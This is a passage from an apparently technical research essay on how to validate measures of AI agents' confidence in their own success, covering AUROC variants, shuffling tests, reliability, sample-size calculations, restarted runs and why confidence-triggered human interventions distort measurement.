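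Acting on an accurate warning can even do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict when agents would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions from HotpotQA, this cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% or less. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost at most 4 percentage points. The effect of intervening is

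change in success rate = failure rate × recovery rate − success rate × disruption rate.

The recovery rate is the share of failing attempts that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of successful attempts that it turns into failures. Both depend on more than how well the warnings predict failure.

Intervention advantage therefore belongs in a study of oversight, where it would also depend on who takes over. Outcome confidence is the better main target for a study of metacognition, because the final result is usually easier to judge than a single step. Step confidence is worth analyzing separately, in simulations that can check each action. Whatever the target, researchers should choose the main measure and the criterion for success before they see the results, as Hathidara did.

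### Evidence that sensitivity improves decisions

Measuring metacognitive sensitivity is only worth the effort if more informative confidence leads to better decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested this with 110 people, who judged which of four colours was most common in a moving cloud of dots. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Different groups received advice from AIs that differed in accuracy and sensitivity.

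| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice | Prediction for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than one that was right 66% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.89, because people could tell when to ignore the less accurate AI.

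The predictions in the last column come from applying Li and Steyvers' model to someone who is right 55% of the time and knows it. She follows the AI whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than she is. Her final accuracy is then

c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + δ)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], with r = [logit(c) − logit(θ)]/δ − δ/2.

Here c is her own accuracy, θ is the AI's accuracy, logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and δ is the distance in standard deviations between the AI's confidence when right and when wrong. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's correct answers that she ignores, and Φ(r + δ) is the share of its errors that she ignores. The first term counts the questions she gets right by trusting herself, and the second counts those she gets right by following the AI. If the AI's confidence is uninformative, she goes with her own answers or the AI's, whichever are more accurate.

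The benefit was small at the levels of sensitivity that agents usually reach. When the AI's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.76, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 69%. People in the experiment also made single judgements and saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how much to trust the AI's confidence. Someone supervising an agent has to decide whether to intervene mid-task, without knowing the outcome, and intervening might disrupt work that was going well.

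### The parts of the study

The table lists the main parts of a validation study, with the closest existing work and what a new study would add.

| Part | Closest existing work | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure fixed in advance | Hathidara: 128 household tasks | Stronger agents and several kinds of task |
| Damaged confidence | Rahnev: 92 people judging images | Damaging one kind of knowledge at a time |
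| Changes that shouldn't matter | Dai and Wang: confidence scales on about 3,100 single questions | Changing the scale, length and step limit for agents |
| Reliability | Rahnev: 70 people over six days | Repeated runs of several agents |
| Baselines | Lin and colleagues: four agent runs, up to 50 steps | The agent's own initial confidence as a baseline |
| Restarted runs | Shen and colleagues: 47 failed programming attempts | A highest possible AUROC for each step |
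| Benefit of stepping in | Zhang and colleagues: 84 household tasks in the main test | Reporting it alongside sensitivity |

### Damaging one kind of knowledge at a time

Rahnev's corruption test can't show whether an agent's score came from recognising hard tasks or from predicting how a particular attempt would go. If the agent attempts each task several times, researchers can corrupt these two kinds of knowledge separately.

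Researchers can remove foresight by shuffling the confidences stated at a given step among all attempts at the same task. Each task's average confidence stays the same, so the confidences still reflect the agent's knowledge of difficulty. Researchers can remove that knowledge by drawing one random amount per task and adding it to every confidence for that task. This doesn't change how the attempts within a task are ranked by confidence.

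Suppose the within-task AUROC at a given step is 0.70. On average, shuffling should lower it as follows.

| Tasks with shuffled confidences | Expected within-task AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| A quarter | 0.65 |
| Half | 0.60 |
| All | 0.50 |

Adding a random amount to each task should leave it at 0.70. Pooled AUROC would usually fall in both cases if the agent had both kinds of knowledge, so a drop wouldn't show which kind was missing.

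These results follow from how AUROC works, so for AUROC the test mainly catches mistakes in the analysis. The test is more useful for measures that software has to fit, and for rules such as taking the lowest confidence in an attempt. It also shows how large a loss the study could detect. If each agent's score has a standard error of 0.025, the study would probably miss a difference between 0.70 and 0.66 but usually detect one between 0.70 and 0.60.

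### Changes that should leave the measure alone

The confidence scale is the easiest thing to vary. Researchers can show the model the recorded history up to a step and ask for its confidence again on a scale of 0–20 instead of 0–100, without letting it act. Each test requires only one short answer, and the attempt and its outcome stay the same. If the within-task AUROC changes a lot, studies that use different scales can't be safely compared.

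Asking an agent for its confidence might also change how it works. A study can check for this by running some attempts without asking and comparing success rates.

Length is harder to vary without changing the task. One option is to add steps that require no judgement, such as an extra confirmation page on a booking site. If the agent judges its work equally well on both versions, its score should stay the same. The pooled score could still change, because each attempt would now include more confidence ratings.

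A higher step limit turns some failures into successes, so it changes what the agent is predicting. The prompt should state the limit, and researchers should compare the measure under a lower and a higher limit on tasks where no attempt reaches the lower one. The limit doesn't affect the outcome of those tasks, so it shouldn't affect the measure.

The effect of task difficulty on the measure is the hardest to test. An agent may know less about its chances on hard tasks, so a lower score there could come from the agent or from a flaw in the measure. Researchers can separate the two by testing the measure on programs that take the true chance of success at each step and add a known amount of noise. A good measure should give equally noisy programs the same score on easy and hard tasks. This requires estimating the true chance of success, which researchers can do by restarting runs from each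 step and counting how often they succeed.

### Reliability, baselines and margins of error

To estimate split-half reliability, researchers would divide the tasks in half, score every agent on each half and check whether the agents rank in the same order. The result depends on how much the agents differ. With a standard error of 0.025, reliability would be about 0.8 if the agents' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, but only about 0.4 if it were 0.02. A low figure could therefore mean that the agents have similar true scores.

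To measure repeat reliability, the study has to run the agents again later. In Rahnev's data, people's scores varied widely from day to day. Agents don't get tired, but their scores can change when companies update the models or websites change, so the repeat needs the same model version and a fixed copy of the environment. If the study trains agents, it should also repeat the training from different random starts.

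The baselines should use only what is known at the step being evaluated, such as the step number and the apparent difficulty of the task. Another baseline is the confidence the agent stated before it began. If the agent's confidence at step 10 ranks attempts at the same task no better than its initial confidence did, there is no evidence that it learned about its chances of success by monitoring its work.

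To estimate margins of error, researchers should resample whole tasks, with all their attempts, because attempts at the same task share its difficulty. Hathidara did this for the live agents. For the recorded attempts, he resampled single steps and acknowledges that the resulting intervals are too narrow.

If the researchers fit a model, such as a recalibration curve, they have to refit it in every resample, or the interval will understate the uncertainty. When Lin and colleagues did this, the interval for the calibration error of recalibrated confidence was 0.017–0.133, about twice as wide as the interval of 0.018–0.076 from a model fitted only once.

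### How many attempts the study needs

Within-task AUROC uses only tasks with both outcomes. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing both outcomes is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability that six independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 0.97 at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.26 at 95%. The agent also has to run at a setting that lets its attempts differ.

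The number of usable tasks determines the margin of error. When confidence is close to uninformative, the AUROC for a task with m successes and k failures has a variance of about (m + k + 1)/(12mk). With three of each, the standard deviation is 0.25, so an estimate from a single task is very imprecise. The next table shows roughly what a study would need for a 95% interval of ±0.05, assuming one confidence score per attempt and equally hard tasks.

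| Success rate | Chance of both outcomes in six attempts | Usable tasks needed | Total tasks | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 121 | 125 | 750 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.74 | 147 | 199 | 1,200 |
| 95% | 0.26 | 171 | 645 | 3,900 |

Testing a strong agent takes about five times as many attempts as testing one that succeeds half the time. Giving the strong agent 20 attempts per task instead of six would reduce the number of tasks to about 173 but still require about 3,500 attempts, so using harder tasks is a better solution.

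Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a study needs even more of them to get enough with both successes and failures. Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded in 20% of attempts, but only 20 of 128 test tasks had both outcomes. If the tasks had been equally hard, even two attempts at each would have produced about 41 such tasks. At the observed rate of 20 in 128, a study would need about 940 tasks to get 147 with both outcomes.

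Measuring the effect of training takes more data than many studies collect. The width of Hathidara's intervals suggests that a study would need about 125 usable tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.05 in within-task AUROC. His comparisons on the household tasks had between 7 and 13.

A pilot can identify tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Hathidara selected 45 such tasks for training. The interval for the untrained agent's early within-task AUROC on these tasks was 0.628 to 0.721, about half as wide as on the test tasks. The main study should use new attempts at the selected tasks, and its results would apply only to tasks of middling difficulty for that agent. To compare two agents, researchers would need tasks of middling difficulty for both.

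### Restarted runs as a reference

An agent's AUROC needs a reference value like the one d′ provides in human experiments. Researchers could estimate one by restarting many runs from the same step and counting how many succeed. Shen and colleagues used restarts to find where attempts went wrong, and Zhang and colleagues used them to compare interventions. Using them to estimate the highest possible AUROC would be new.

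Suppose that, at each of two steps in a task, half of the attempts are in a good position and half are in a bad one. At both steps, the agent judges its position correctly 75% of the time. It states high confidence when it judges the position to be good and low confidence otherwise.

| | Success from a good position | Success from a bad position | Highest possible AUROC | Agent's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
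| Step 3 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Step 10 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The agent's AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.65 although it is no better at recognising its position. A corrected measure could divide its distance from 0.5 by the largest possible distance:

(AUROC − ½) / (highest possible AUROC − ½).

This gives 0.5 at both steps. The measure plays a similar role to the M-ratio, but it doesn't need two response options or bell curves. It may be less constant with more than two kinds of position, so it would have to pass the same tests as any other measure, including the one with artificial forecasters.

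Like the M-ratio, it is also unstable when its denominator is small. If the highest possible AUROC is 0.52, an error of 0.02 in the agent's AUROC changes the result by 1. The measure is therefore useless at the start of a task, when all attempts are in much the same position.

The estimates need many restarts. At a true success rate of 50%, 16 restarts give a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and 100 restarts give 5. With 16 restarts from each, a position with a 40% chance of success will look better than one with a 60% chance about 9% of the time. Researchers should also use half of the restarts to rank the positions and the other half to score the ranking. Otherwise, the same lucky runs would raise a position's rank and count as evidence that the rank was right, so the estimate of the highest possible AUROC would be too high.

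Some simulations may need fewer restarts. Zhang and colleagues usually ran each option only once. When they repeated two of the options five times at 72 household steps and 72 steps in a science simulation, the best option changed at 4.2% of the household steps and 8.3% of the science steps. But choosing between options is easier than estimating a probability, especially when one option is clearly better.

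A restart has to restore both the environment and everything the agent had read and written. Zhang and colleagues kept a replay only if it matched the original attempt at every step. In a simulation, researchers could also redraw the facts hidden from the agent at each restart, keeping them consistent with what it has seen. The highest possible AUROC would then reflect only what the agent could know.

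Restarts also let researchers use tasks that a strong agent completes in every attempt. For example, an agent may succeed in all six attempts at a task even though its chance of success was 99% at step 10 of one attempt and 70% at step 10 of another. The task would contribute nothing to the score without restarts, but researchers can use them to estimate these chances and check whether the agent was less confident in the attempt with the lower chance.

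### Why interventions must be off

If an agent's low confidence prompts someone to help it, the help changes the outcomes that the study uses to judge the confidence. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in 100 attempts, of which 80 succeed, and 30% in another 100, of which 20 succeed. Its AUROC is 0.80. If a human instead takes over all the low-confidence attempts and makes most of them succeed, the AUROC calculated from the final outcomes will be much lower.

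| | High confidence: successes | High confidence: failures | Low confidence: successes | Low confidence: failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Human takes over at low confidence | 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 | 0.40 |

The agent's warnings were equally good in both cases, but the successful rescues make them look worse than chance. Hospitals have the same problem with early-warning scores, which alert staff to patients who may be getting worse. If staff treat those patients and they recover, the alerts look false.

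Lin and colleagues recommend switching off any intervention that depends on confidence during the measurement, or correcting for its effect. One correction is to intervene in a random half of the low-confidence attempts and use the other half to see what happens without intervention. Counting each attempt in that other half twice restores the original balance between high and low confidence.

Tasks with irreversible actions, such as spending a traveller's money, need a simulated version in which the agent can be allowed to fail during measurement. Researchers can then measure the benefit of intervening separately, by restarting the agent from the same steps with and without the intervention. Lin and colleagues point out that help is most useful before an irreversible action.

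### The objection from cost, and a smaller study

Such a study may cost more than most research groups can afford. Measuring one agent on 200 tasks with six attempts each takes 1,200 runs. Restarting 100 of those attempts from five steps each, with 100 restarts per step, adds 50,000 partial runs. If a full run cost one dollar, the attempts would cost $1,200 and the restarts up to $50,000. Having people check the outcome labels would add to the cost.

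The resources needed depend heavily on the setting. They are modest for small models in text simulations. Hathidara's training runs, including preliminary and failed ones, took about 200 hours of processor time on a single H200 chip. For the strongest current models on programming or browser tasks, the full design may be unrealistic. Existing recordings can't easily replace it. In the literature they surveyed, Lin and colleagues found no public collection that covers several kinds of agent task under a common protocol for comparing confidence estimates.

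A smaller version could follow Vasudev and colleagues, who used a pilot of 50 household tasks to predict whether intervening would help. The agent failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was about 12%, and the disruption rate was about 56%. From these rates, their formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The best statistically significant gain in the full evaluation of 202 tasks was 2.8 points, so the formula predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the size. The pilot's disruption rate was also uncertain. If they ran each task three times, it came from only 16 successful attempts, which would give a 95% interval of about 33% to 77%.

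For metacognitive sensitivity, a small study could use 50 tasks that the agent solves about half the time, with six attempts at each and all interventions off. These 300 runs would give a within-task AUROC with a margin of error of about 0.08, and would also be enough for the shuffling test, the baselines and the changes of confidence scale. Restarts could be limited to one step in each of 20 attempts, with 50 restarts per step, which would add 1,000 partial runs.

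If the study also measures the benefit of intervening, it may not need to try every option at every step. Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of their improvement when they trained on only a quarter of the runs with an intervention.

A study of this size could show that a measure is misleading. If pooled AUROC were 0.75 but within-task AUROC were 0.50, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.58, the agent could at best weakly predict which of its attempts at a task would succeed. The study couldn't reliably distinguish an agent with a within-task AUROC of 0.55 from one with 0.60, and 20 attempts with restarts would be too few to validate the corrected measure.
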